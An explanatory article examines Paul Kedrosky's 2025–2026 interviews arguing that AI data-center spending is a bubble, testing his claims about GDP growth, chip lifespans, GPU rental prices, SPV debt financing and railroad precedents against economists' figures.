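# Paul Kedrosky's interviews on the AI investment bubble

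## Who is Paul Kedrosky, and what does he say AI spending is doing to the economy?

Paul Kedrosky is a venture investor and writer who has argued in podcasts and interviews since 2025 that spending on artificial intelligence is an economic bubble. He told the journalist Derek Thompson, in the episode *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst* of Thompson's podcast *Plain English*, that he is a partner at SK Ventures, a firm that backs very young companies, and a fellow at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. He said he also writes a newsletter that goes to hedge funds and other professional investors, a habit from his earlier career at a brokerage firm. He sells analysis to investors, so he has a commercial interest in being heard on this subject.

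His main appearances were these:

- August 2025: *Tech Brew Ride Home*, a technology news podcast (MacVoices' *Podcast Pick* (2025) recommended the episode on 11 August)
- 23 September 2025: *Plain English*, which Thompson re-aired in January 2026 as one of the best episodes of the year
- About November 2025: *Today, Explained*, Vox's daily news podcast
- November 2025: *Odd Lots*, Bloomberg's podcast on markets
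- 3 December 2025 (recording date): a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman for Krugman's newsletter
- March 2026: *Plain English* again

The earliest interview found is the one from August 2025, but there may be older ones. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, Kedrosky (2026) wrote in November that he began speaking about the boom in a focused way "almost two years ago".

The spending is capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. Here the assets are data centers, buildings full of computers with the power and cooling to run them. Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that come mostly from Nvidia. Training a model means building or improving it, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the few companies, such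 as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, that operate the largest data centers. The concrete and walls are a small part of a data center's cost. Kedrosky told Thompson in September 2025 that chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost, and told Krugman in December that they make up 60 to 70 percent.

In March 2026, Thompson (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, asked Kedrosky for his thesis, and Kedrosky insisted as part of his answer that AI is "an incredibly important technology". In an infrastructure bubble, as he uses the term, companies build more than can repay the money they raised for it. He says railroads were a good idea, yet owners still abandoned about half the track they had laid in the peak years. Evidence that AI works well therefore doesn't refute his argument. A critic has to show that customers will pay enough, soon enough, to cover the cost of the buildings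 and chips.

### Half of all growth

Kedrosky became interested because he suspected that AI spending had grown large enough to affect gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. He did the calculation for the first half of 2025 and concluded that data centers "probably accounted for something like half of GDP growth". He told Thompson that he ran it four or five different ways, trying to prove himself wrong.

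The claim concerns growth, and a category of spending can supply half of an economy's growth while being a small part of the economy. In a July 2025 newsletter post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Kedrosky passed on one analyst's estimate that AI capex might reach about 2 percent of GDP that year. If that spending rises fast while everything else barely moves, it will account for most of GDP growth. Conditions in early 2025 were close to that. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three Bank of Italy economists, reports that GDP shrank at an annualized rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at a rate of 3.8 percent in the second.

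In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, Kedrosky told Krugman that one of his methods was to add up the spending that companies had announced. He said companies are eager to publish these numbers, partly because a huge budget may scare competitors away. Krugman had tried using the government's national accounts and given up. The usual shortcut is to add together spending on information equipment, communications equipment and software. Krugman said this total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out the construction of data centers, which is in another category. Economists at the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), make a similar complaint in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, noting that the accounts have no line for AI and that the line for computers includes ordinary office machines.

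Company announcements also have problems as a source. They cover spending worldwide, and Microsoft said that only somewhat more than half of its planned $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would go to the United States. They include capex unrelated to AI but omit capacity that hyperscalers lease from other companies. And if firms announce big numbers to frighten rivals, as Kedrosky believes, those numbers are a poor basis for a careful estimate. Kedrosky also speaks loosely about the totals. He told Krugman that AI capex was probably running above $1 trillion a year, but Carpinelli and colleagues count a little over $275 billion at eight large technology companies in the first three quarters of 2025, a pace of about $370 billion a year.

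Kedrosky's estimate of the share of growth that came from AI spending rose over time. He put it at "something like half" in September 2025 and "more than half" in December, when he added that the spending had arguably kept the country out of a recession. By March 2026 his estimate was "50 to 80 percent", depending on the quarter and on whose numbers one used.

### Taking out the imports

The main problem with all these figures is that much of the hardware is imported. GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports, because the spending totals include foreign goods. A server from Mexico is therefore added as investment and subtracted as an import, so its net effect on GDP is zero.

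Kedrosky's method, as he described it to Krugman, doesn't correct for imported parts. Suppose a country's output grows from $1,000 to $1,020 in a year, and its companies spend $10 more on data centers than they did the year before. Dividing that $10 by the $20 of growth attributes half the growth to data centers. But TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* puts imported parts at roughly 75 percent of a data center's cost. At that ratio, $7.50 of the extra spending goes to foreign factories, and domestic work on data centers supplies $2.50 of the $20, or one eighth.

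Several economists have made this calculation. Carpinelli and colleagues did so for the first three quarters of 2025. Soto and colleagues built a quarterly series from software, data centers, power facilities and computers, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) published some of the results. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley of the bank ING compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) covers the third quarter of 2026.

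| Period | Source | AI or technology investment, imports included | After subtracting imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | about 70% of growth (a figure they take from the research firm Evercore ISI) | about 28% of growth |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Axios | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Axios | 1.18 of 2.1 points (56%) | 0.73 of 2.1 points (35%) |
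| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | positive | roughly zero, leaving out construction |

The 28 percent comes from adding the two quarters in the Bank of Italy figures, which gives 0.9 points out of 3.2. Carpinelli and colleagues put the share over nine months lower, at around 20 percent, because growth was strong in the third quarter and technology contributed little to it. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reported that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, called the contribution of AI investment in 2025 "basically zero". The quarterly figures also vary with the timing of shipments. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 percent after revision, and analysts cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026)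 estimated that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 points off it, as buyers hurried to import before a December tariff.

So Kedrosky's "half" is a fair, even cautious, estimate of AI's share of the rise in spending, but it is nearly double AI's likely contribution to growth in U.S. output. The later range is harder to defend. Figures near the top of it come from early 2025, when growth was weakest, and don't subtract imports. The best known is from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software. Knightley notes that this equipment category also includes photocopiers and medical instruments. The recession claim is also hard to defend. The Bank of Italy figures show that without technology investment, net of imports, the economy would have shrunk by 0.9 percent in the first quarter of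 2025 and grown by 3.2 percent in the second, which is a weak half-year but not a recession.

The corrected numbers may be somewhat low. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify some servers and may miss income that American chip designers earn on hardware made overseas. When they measure the output of technology industries directly, they find that it accounts for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, though that figure covers the whole sector and so overstates AI's contribution. Capex also excludes the consumer spending that comes from stock market gains. Knightley guesses that share gains since the release of ChatGPT add about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, assuming households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. A fall in AI stocks would put that spending at risk, so the economy may depend on AI more than the investment figures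 alone suggest.

### The dog and the mailman

Kedrosky cares about the number because he thinks it affects policy. The United States raised tariffs steeply in 2025 and the economy kept growing, which tempted people to credit the tariffs. He compares people who do so to his dog, who barks when the mailman comes. When the mailman leaves, as he does every day, the dog concludes that barking works. Officials with the same "bad model of causality", as he put it to Krugman, will see growth that data centers produced and decide that the country needs more tariffs.

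The warning holds even if AI investment accounts for a fifth or a quarter of growth rather than half, because it requires only that something other than tariffs contributed. But Kedrosky goes too far when he tells Krugman that AI capex "was the reason" the economy held up. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, consumer spending added 1.7 percentage points to growth in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.4 in the third, while technology net of imports added 0.6 and 0.2. Kedrosky saw that the economy held up during the AI boom and credited the boom. The boom is also less separate from tariffs than the story implies. Axios noted that the Trump administration largely shielded AI hardware from its broad tariffs, so the boom is poor evidence of how an industry does when it has to pay them.

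### Capital for everyone else

He connects tariffs to a second argument, that AI is starving other businesses of money. His precedent is the telecom boom of the 1990s, which he calls a "death star" in the transcript published in *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (Thompson, 2025). As investors poured money into telecom networks, small manufacturers had to pay more for capital, so they needed higher margins just as Chinese competition arrived. Kedrosky blames some of the loss of factory jobs on this. The timing fits less closely than he suggests, because China joined the World Trade Organization only in December 2001, after the telecom boom had peaked.

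He sees the same thing happening now through the hurdle rate, the return an investor demands before backing a project. A manufacturer that hopes to bring production back under the new tariffs has to raise money. Investors compare its plan with data centers, where expected returns look very high, and ask it to match those returns, which few manufacturers can do. Kedrosky told Krugman that if the tariffs then seem to fail, the government may raise them further, even though the real problem was a shortage of capital.

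Kedrosky argues that capital goes to data centers even where a small machine shop offers the same return, because data centers can absorb much larger investments. He asks Thompson to imagine running a private equity firm with $500 billion to invest. Putting it into $5 million deals would mean keeping track of many small companies, and partners do not want to sit on 40 boards. They would much rather write "30 separate $50 billion checks". (Thirty such checks would total three times the fund, but the argument also works with ten.)

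There is decent evidence that investment outside AI has been weak. By Knightley's count, business investment other than technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026; he says technology "cannibalised" other investment. In February 2026 an analyst at Pantheon Macroeconomics calculated that corporate investment in equipment would have been shrinking without AI (Edwards, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, 2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that all the growth in capital spending at listed companies came from the largest firms that were positive about AI.

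Other sectors would weaken if AI spending were starving them of capital, but they could also weaken for other reasons. Knightley himself blames the slump in home building on high mortgage rates and unaffordable prices, and the decline in chip plant construction on the end of a federal subsidy program. Tariffs and uncertainty about them could hold back a manufacturer as much as a high hurdle rate could. Kedrosky's explanation depends on lenders or funds turning down factories in favor of data centers, and none of these studies documents such a case.

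The clearer signs of crowding out involve workers and materials. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction crews, and notes that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent. He thinks interest rates now matter less than this direct competition for resources. Home building fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the same quarter, a drop that Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes to data centers. Krugman had suggested to Kedrosky a comparison with "Dutch disease", the decline of manufacturing in the Netherlands after the country found natural gas. Baker's evidence fits that comparison well, since in both cases a booming sector bids up the price of what everyone else needs.

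Either kind of crowding out weakens the claim about growth. Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* argued in autumn 2025 that without the boom, much of the money and many of the workers would have gone to other sectors, so growth would have fallen by less than data centers contributed. If Kedrosky is right that AI took capital from manufacturers, some of the growth he credits to data centers would have come from factories instead.

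## Why does he think data centers will not earn back their cost?

Kedrosky estimates that chips make up more than half the cost of a data center, and he told Thompson that most of the rest goes to cooling and energy. The mix varies with the data center's purpose. A company training models needs Nvidia's newest chips, while one that mainly answers users' requests can use cheaper ones.

Most of the money therefore goes into the part with the shortest life. For example, a $10 billion data center might contain $6 billion of chips. The owner uses up $1 billion of them a year if they last six years, or $2 billion a year if they last three. The other $4 billion, spread over 20 years, adds $200 million a year either way. So the owner needs about $1.2 billion a year from customers if the chips last six years, or $2.2 billion if they last three, before paying for electricity, staff or interest.

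### Bananas and race cars

Kedrosky told Krugman that a data center full of GPUs is like "a warehouse full of bananas". Railroads, canals and rural power lines lasted for decades, so other people could use them after the original investors had lost their money. Krugman brought up the fiber-optic cable of the 1990s, which outlived the companies that laid it. When he asked whether this boom would leave only burned-out chips, Kedrosky agreed that it would.

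In July 2025, Kedrosky gave the usual reason that chips lose value quickly, which is that better chips replace them. He wrote in the newsletter post that Willison quoted that data centers ride "declining-cost technology curves" and need frequent new hardware to protect their margins. By December he was emphasizing wear instead. He told Krugman that heat wears out many chips at the largest data centers before better ones come along, so obsolescence is not the main problem there.

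He attributes the damage to training, which runs chips at full load day and night. Inference wears them less because its load varies, falling at night when people send fewer requests. He compares two cars that were each driven for about 50 hours in a year, one in two 24-hour races and the other to church every Sunday. Any buyer would prefer the second. He said that many chips fail in their first two or three years, with a mean time between failures of about two and a half years. Others slow down but keep running, which makes them hard to find.

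### How often chips fail

Kedrosky's figures for chip failures are inconsistent. He told Krugman to expect a failure "every 3 or 4 hours" in a data center with 10,000 to 20,000 chips. But if the average chip ran for two and a half years (about 21,900 hours) between failures, one would fail every 2.2 hours among 10,000 chips and every 1.1 hours among 20,000. At one failure every 3 or 4 hours, the average chip would run for 3.4 to 4.6 years between failures with 10,000 chips and 6.8 to 9.1 years with 20,000.

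He named no source for the "3 or 4 hours", but it resembles a well-known figure from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about one every 3.1 hours.

An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has died. Thousands of GPUs work in lockstep in a training run of this kind, so any fault, including a software bug or a bad cable, can stop the whole job until engineers restart it from a saved copy. In the Llama 3 run, 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions, or about 246, involved GPUs or their memory. If each chip failed every two and a half years on average, there would have been about 970 failures. Even if all 246 interruptions had killed a chip, the average time between failures would be close to ten years per chip. That estimate comes from only 54 days of operation, though, and chips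 may fail more often as they age.

More recent data from Meta point the same way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 155 of them and faulty GPU computation caused 50. Computation faults had been the leading cause until Meta fixed specific faults and began isolating misbehaving chips. Cooling and thermal parts caused only three interruptions. Heat may also have caused some of the memory faults, but the list gives little direct support for Kedrosky's explanation. It gives more support to his remark about chips that go wrong quietly. Corrupted calculations caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines after investigations lasting from hours to days. The number of interruptions can therefore be much higher than the number of broken parts.

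The highest published rate comes from *ReviveMoE* (2026), which reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Over a year that is 24 to 60 percent, a range that includes the 40 percent implied by Kedrosky's two and a half years. But the figure covers hardware in general. If it counts servers, which typically hold eight GPUs each, the rate per chip is far lower. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, notes that operators also take machines out of service as a precaution or because they have slowed down, so removals do not match defects one for one.

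Failures cost money even when they don't destroy the chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44 percent of the time for useful training. Their new method raises that to 80 percent by letting healthy groups of chips keep training while one group restarts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records to project that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to handle GPU failures. On $6 billion of chips, that would add $300 million to $1.2 billion.

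None of these studies compares the lifespan of chips used for training with that of chips used for inference, so the race-car argument is plausible but untested. It also conflicts with a forecast Kedrosky made. He told Krugman that training makes up about 60 percent of data center work and that the amount of training will have to decline. If he is right, chips will spend more of their lives on inference, which is gentler on them, and should last longer.

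### The powered shell

Kedrosky says the industry's answer is that the owner keeps a "powered shell", meaning the building, grid connection and cooling, and can install new chips when the old ones need replacing. He told Krugman that this assumes away the problem. Even if the owner got the shell for free, they would still have to pay again for the chips, which are most of the cost.

His arithmetic is right even if chips last as long as the industry expects. Over 18 years, the owner of the $10 billion data center would spend $18 billion on three sets of chips if each set lasted six years, or $36 billion on six sets if each lasted three, compared with $4 billion for the shell. His reply works best against the regional officials who, he says, offer large tax breaks because they see data centers as the factories of a new industrial revolution. Data centers are a less permanent gain than these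 officials suppose, because the chips need replacing every few years.

Refilling the shell would not necessarily lose money. The owner can wait to see what customers are paying before ordering a second set of chips, and that set should do more computing per dollar than the first. The shell may also be worth more than it cost to build. Kedrosky himself told Krugman that some companies buy land with access to power, with no plan to build on it, because they expect a data center developer to want it later.

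### Three years or six

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. CoAI's newsletter article *Burry was right about the chips* reports that Google and Microsoft lengthened this period from three years to six, and Meta from three to five and a half. A longer period raises reported profit without bringing in any cash. In the example above, going from three years to six would add $1 billion a year to profit.

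Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, attacked this practice in late 2025. In a post quoted in Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, he called it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and said that the chips would be obsolete in two or three years. He estimated that companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion through 2028. DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025) compares the practice to that of Bitcoin miners, who spread the cost of their machines over five years although the machines had an estimated economic life of 16 months. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a warning from *The Economist* that server lives of one to two years could cut $2 trillion to $4 trillion from the value of the big technology companies. Kedrosky distanced himself somewhat from Burry and told Krugman that the issue was "somewhat misunderstood".

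Defenders of the longer schedules point to old chips that are still in use, but rental prices are better evidence because a working chip can be worthless. A GPU cloud executive who makes money renting out old chips said in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* that the company still runs chips it has fully written off, and that the naysayers had been "completely wrong". Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a chip loses its value once electricity and cooling cost more than its output will sell for. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could bring that point closer, since CoAI puts its cost per token, the unit of text that models process, at a tenth of the current generation's.

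Thompson raised those prices when Kedrosky returned to *Plain English* in March 2026. He cited the investor Gavin Baker, who had written that H100 rental prices had risen over the previous two months and that even six-year-old A100s were running at full capacity. "That doesn't sound like bananas to me," Thompson said.

Data from firms that collect rental prices support Baker's view that prices have risen. *GPU depreciation*, an anonymous wiki page, cites an index of one-year contracts from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Charts of the Week*, from a16z, a venture firm that invests in AI, cites the data company Silicon Data for a rise in both H100 and A100 prices in 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) uses figures for later in the year from Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing power. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports the cloud company Nebius's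 own announcement of a price increase. Price levels differ a good deal, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows by comparing completed deals with advertised rates.

| Date | H100, per hour | Type of price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | *GPU depreciation* |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | *GPU depreciation* |
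| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | cloud rental | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | cloud rental | 정 |
| 1 October 2026 | $4.50, up from $3.85 | Nebius's on-demand price | TMTPost |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | completed deals | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | median advertised rate | EconoTimes |

Only rows with the same type of price are comparable, but both pairs show a rise, and Nebius's own price rose too. These increases affect whether a chip can pay for itself in three years or needs closer to six. *GPU depreciation* calculates that a $40,000 H100, busy 85 percent of the time, must earn about $0.90 an hour beyond its running costs to pay for itself in six years, or about $1.80 to do so in three. At the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, a three-year payback was impossible. At $2.74, the owner could set aside the $1.80 and have $0.94 an hour left for electricity and other costs.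 The market looked much more favorable to Kedrosky's case when he spoke to Krugman than it did a year later.

One of his three replies to Thompson was that a chip's lifespan depends on how its owner used it, so it is misleading to claim that chips in general last longer than expected. This is a fair caution, because rental prices reflect only the chips that still work, not how many have failed. A high price for a model released in 2022 also doesn't prove that any particular chip has lasted since then.

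He also argued that Nvidia limits supply to protect its 73 percent gross margins, which makes old chips artificially scarce. 정 likewise attributes the rise to a shortage, with buyers who can't get newer chips turning to H100s. Prices could fall quickly if supply caught up. Until then, owners collect the rent, which helps them recover the cost of a chip whether it comes from scarcity or quality.

His last reply was that cheaper chips designed for inference will undercut Nvidia's and make them obsolete. He named Taalas, a Toronto company, and said its chips produce about 75 times as many tokens per second. He had told Krugman that this argument from technological change was secondary, but by March he was relying on it at least as much as on the argument about heat. He called the strength of old chips "a transient phenomenon". It had lasted at least eight months by late November, when EconoTimes'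 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported another weekly gain for the H100.

Kedrosky told Thompson that none of this made it likely that an H100 would last fifteen years rather than two. But the depreciation schedules in dispute run to five or six years. The rental evidence suggests that two years is too short an estimate of the chip's economic life. Six years is still unproven, since the oldest H100s are only about four years old.

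### Ten percent of all wages

A long chip life helps only if customers pay enough each year. Kedrosky told Krugman that he keeps seeing forecasts that assume AI will capture a small share of a huge market. One assumes that AI will capture 10 percent of the world's spending on labor, which is about $35 trillion a year, for revenue of $3.5 trillion. He compares this with the old business plan that needs only 5 percent of the Chinese market. He says companies either succeed or fail in China, and no company gets a share automatically.

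His stronger objection is that AI would shrink the market it enters. Employers buy AI labor because it is cheaper, and competition between AI companies should push the price down further. If AI took over work that used to cost $3.5 trillion in wages and did it for a tenth of that, AI companies would collect $350 billion, and employers and their customers would keep the rest.

This refutes the $3.5 trillion figure, but data centers can pay for themselves on much less. Thompson put AI spending at about $700 billion a year in March 2026. If spending stays at that level, revenue must eventually reach at least $700 billion a year, plus running costs and a profit. Since $700 billion is 2 percent of $35 trillion, AI would have to do 2 percent of the world's paid work to earn that amount if its work were priced the same as human work. At a tenth of that price, it would have to do 20 percent. So Kedrosky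 is right that the price matters a great deal. But he doesn't forecast it, and without a forecast his objection shows that the optimists' number is unreliable, not that revenue will fall short.

Lower prices can also lead people to buy more. a16z reports that in early 2026 the price of paid tokens fell from about 90 to 50 cents per million, while the number of tokens processed roughly doubled. If users paid for all those tokens, total spending rose by about a tenth.

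The other forecast has 5 billion people paying $100 a month, or $6 trillion a year. Krugman objected that 5 billion people can't afford that, which is reason enough to reject the forecast. Kedrosky added, with little evidence, that AI will more likely run free on people's phones. A smaller version of the forecast is harder to dismiss, since about 580 million subscribers at $100 a month would bring in $700 billion a year, though that is still a very large number of people to pay such a price. But Kedrosky also told Krugman that consumers account for perhaps 5 or 6 percent of data center work. If so, most of the money will have to come from businesses, and a forecast of household subscriptions is weak evidence of whether businesses will pay.

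## How does he expect the boom to end, and when?

Kedrosky expects the boom to end in the credit markets. He told Thompson in March 2026 that trouble would spread from lenders to Nvidia, then to the companies that supply data centers with power and cooling, and finally to the price of AI itself. He gave no date in that interview or in his conversation with Krugman three months earlier. It was Thompson who raised the hypothetical of a bubble that "blows up in 2028".

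### Who lends the money

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly out of profits. Kedrosky told Thompson that AI now takes more than half of free cash flow at some of the largest, though he presumably meant cash from operations, since free cash flow is what remains after capex. He said the rest is also used. Technology companies pay employees partly in new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders, and they have traditionally bought shares back to offset this. He said Oracle once bought back $6 billion to $8 billion a year and had recently bought back about $800 million in a quarter, or $3.2 billion a year at that rate.

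With less cash to spare, companies borrow more, often through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that owns a project and borrows for it. Much of the money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance puts the cost of a 200-megawatt frontier data center at $8.2 billion. A typical deal for one might go like this:

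1. A hyperscaler and a private credit fund set up an SPV.
2. The fund and its partners put in, say, $1.6 billion, and the SPV borrows the other $6.6 billion.
3. The SPV builds the data center and the hyperscaler signs a lease.
4. The rent pays the interest on the debt, and the owners keep what is left.

The hyperscaler gets its data center, and the debt often stays off its balance sheet. Investors who buy the debt are lending to a shell company with one building, but Kedrosky told Krugman that they expect the tenant, such as Meta or Google, to keep paying, so they don't care what happens inside the data center. He thinks this leads to overbuilding, because money keeps coming whether or not the computing is profitable. Krugman was reminded of 2008, when investors thought securities were safe because AIG had insured them. But AIG had promised far more than it could pay, whereas Meta and Google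 have large profits. The comparison fits better where the tenant is weaker or already deep in debt.

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is a large example of this structure. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture to finance it, with 80 percent owned by funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and 20 percent by Meta. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend, but the bonds financing it run until 2049. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, the lenders' main protection is a capped payment that Meta has promised to make.

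### Paid to walk away

Kedrosky also objects to what happens when a tenant leaves early. He told Krugman that some contracts require the tenant to pay the net present value of the remaining rent, which is what those future payments are worth today. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a tenant that owed $1 billion a year for ten more years would pay about $7 billion at once. Kedrosky said lenders have told him they don't mind this, because they can use the money to build more. He concluded that "there's a perverse incentive in the system to make bad loans".

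Whether the lender gains from an early exit depends on the discount rate. If the contract uses 7 percent and the lender can earn 7 percent elsewhere, it gains nothing. If the contract uses 5 percent, the payment rises to about $7.7 billion and the lender comes out $700 million ahead. In both cases the lender gets its money and the tenant takes the loss, so the loans are good even though the projects are bad. The clause removes most of the lender's reason to ask whether anyone needs the data center.

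A tenant's wealth doesn't protect lenders once the lease runs out. Thompson suggested in March that AI differs from the railroads because the richest companies in history are building it. Kedrosky replied that this makes lenders more careless. They offer more credit because the tenants won't go broke, and then have to negotiate renewals with companies that can afford to "fight you to the death" over the rent. This is a stronger argument than the one about termination payments, because a hyperscaler can stay solvent and still decline to renew, leaving the SPV with old chips and many years of debt.

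### Nvidia's customers

Lenders also have trouble judging demand, partly because Nvidia finances some of its own customers. Kedrosky told Krugman that Nvidia invests in data center companies on condition that they use its chips, and the money comes back as sales. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and the customer spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake in the customer. At the 73 percent gross margin Kedrosky cites, supplying the chips costs Nvidia only $2.7 billion, so the deal is cheap for Nvidia even if the stake later loses half its value.

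Kedrosky thinks Nvidia wants to lock up the market before rivals can, and that the deals make demand look larger than it is, but he doesn't call them fraud. He gave no estimate of how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from them, so it is hard to know whether they inflate demand by 2 percent or 30. The customer also still needs users of its own, since Nvidia's money buys the chips but doesn't cover years of electricity bills.

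Hoarding distorts demand too. He told Thompson that buyers place early or duplicate orders to keep their place in Nvidia's queue, and he believes its order book may be two or three times real demand. He told Krugman that a utility he called "Allegheny Energy and Power, AEP" had bought 700 megawatts for data centers that never came and was trying to sell it. (AEP is American Electric Power.)

### Four forces

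Kedrosky argues that nobody stops because the boom combines real estate, technology, loose credit and government. He told Krugman that the government contributes by saying the United States is in an existential contest with China and must win, whatever it takes. A property developer sees a lease with an excellent tenant, a lender sees that tenant's credit rating, and a technology company sees a market in which only two or three firms will survive. Each makes a sensible decision based on what it knows, but together they build too much, which Kedrosky calls a rational bubble.

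Kedrosky credits the term to finance theorists, who use it for something else. In their models, investors knowingly pay more than an asset is worth because they expect to sell it for even more. Suppose they want a 10 percent return and see a one-in-five chance each year that the overpriced part falls to zero. That part must then grow by 37.5 percent in every year it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1. Kedrosky's version is closer to a coordination failure, in which nobody is responsible for adding up the total, and it doesn't require investors to bet on resale.

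Kedrosky told Krugman that this is the first bubble to have all four forces. But the railroads, his favorite precedent, had all four too: new technology, borrowed money, land speculation and federal land grants. By November 2026 he had softened the claim, writing that the moment was "perhaps only comparable to the railroads". He also applies the categories loosely. He told Krugman that the 2008 crisis was about real estate and credit, then wrote in November that it was about government and credit. He described the telecom bubble first as technology and some credit, then as technology and real estate. The four forces are useful places to look for trouble, but the list is too flexible to show that this boom is more dangerous than earlier ones.

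### Would it be the first boom without a crash?

Kedrosky told Thompson that if the AI boom didn't end in a reset, it would be "the first time in modern economic history". He said canals, railroads, rural electrification and fiber all ended in one, though one of these examples contradicts him.

| Build-out | Main source of money | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canals, 1820s and 1830s | state borrowing | panic of 1837, then several states defaulted |
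| Railroads, after the Civil War | private investors, with federal land grants | panics of 1873 and 1893 |
| Electric utilities, 1920s | private holding companies with heavy debt | collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire in 1932 |
| Rural electrification, from 1935 | federal loans, mostly to cooperatives | no crash |
| Interstate highways, from 1956 | fuel taxes | no crash |
| Fiber-optic networks, 1990s | private investors, with heavy debt | telecom crash of 2000 to 2002 |

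He may have been thinking of the private utilities of the 1920s, since his November 2026 post says "electrification" without the "rural". The narrower claim that build-outs funded by heavy borrowing have tended to end badly holds up better, but it still rests on only four cases, picked partly because people remember the crashes. AI resembles those cases more as borrowing grows, though the resemblance is weaker as long as hyperscalers pay for much of the build-out from profits.

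Kedrosky's comparison of the boom's size to past spending is too vague to help. He told Krugman that the boom was somewhere between rural electrification and rearmament for the Second World War, when military spending passed a third of U.S. GDP. Even the $700 billion a year that Thompson cited in March 2026 is a little over 2 percent of GDP.

Kedrosky's railroad figures are mostly right. Railroads made up a little over 60 percent of the American stock market in 1900. He said technology now has a similar share, which requires a broad definition of technology, since the official technology sector was about a third of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025. His claim that about half the track from the peak years was eventually abandoned is also close. The American network peaked at about 254,000 miles in 1916 and now has roughly 140,000. He dates the peak of construction to the mid-19th century, but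 most of the track was laid after 1870. Many lines closed only after trucks and cars took their traffic, and the closing of a line that had run for 70 years is weak evidence that building it was a mistake.

The railroad crashes support Kedrosky's argument better, though he got two of the three dates wrong. The panic of 1873 began when Jay Cooke's bank failed after financing the Northern Pacific Railway, but there was no comparable panic in 1878 or 1887. The right dates were probably 1884 and 1893, and Thompson mentioned 1893 later in the conversation. After the 1893 panic, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, which put them under court control, though the trains mostly kept running. Those failures came within a few years of the lines being built, as Kedrosky's argument requires.

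### What to watch for

In the written version of the September 2025 interview, Thompson promised readers "a very specific prediction" of how and why the bubble would pop. Summaries of the episode mention growing use of SPVs and delays in the equipment a data center needs besides chips as warning signs.

Borrowing through SPVs has grown. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance describes hyperscalers moving away from paying for everything themselves, with debt rising and risk passing to investors who are hard to identify. That makes losses harder to trace, but it doesn't show that they are close, because companies can keep using risky loans for years.

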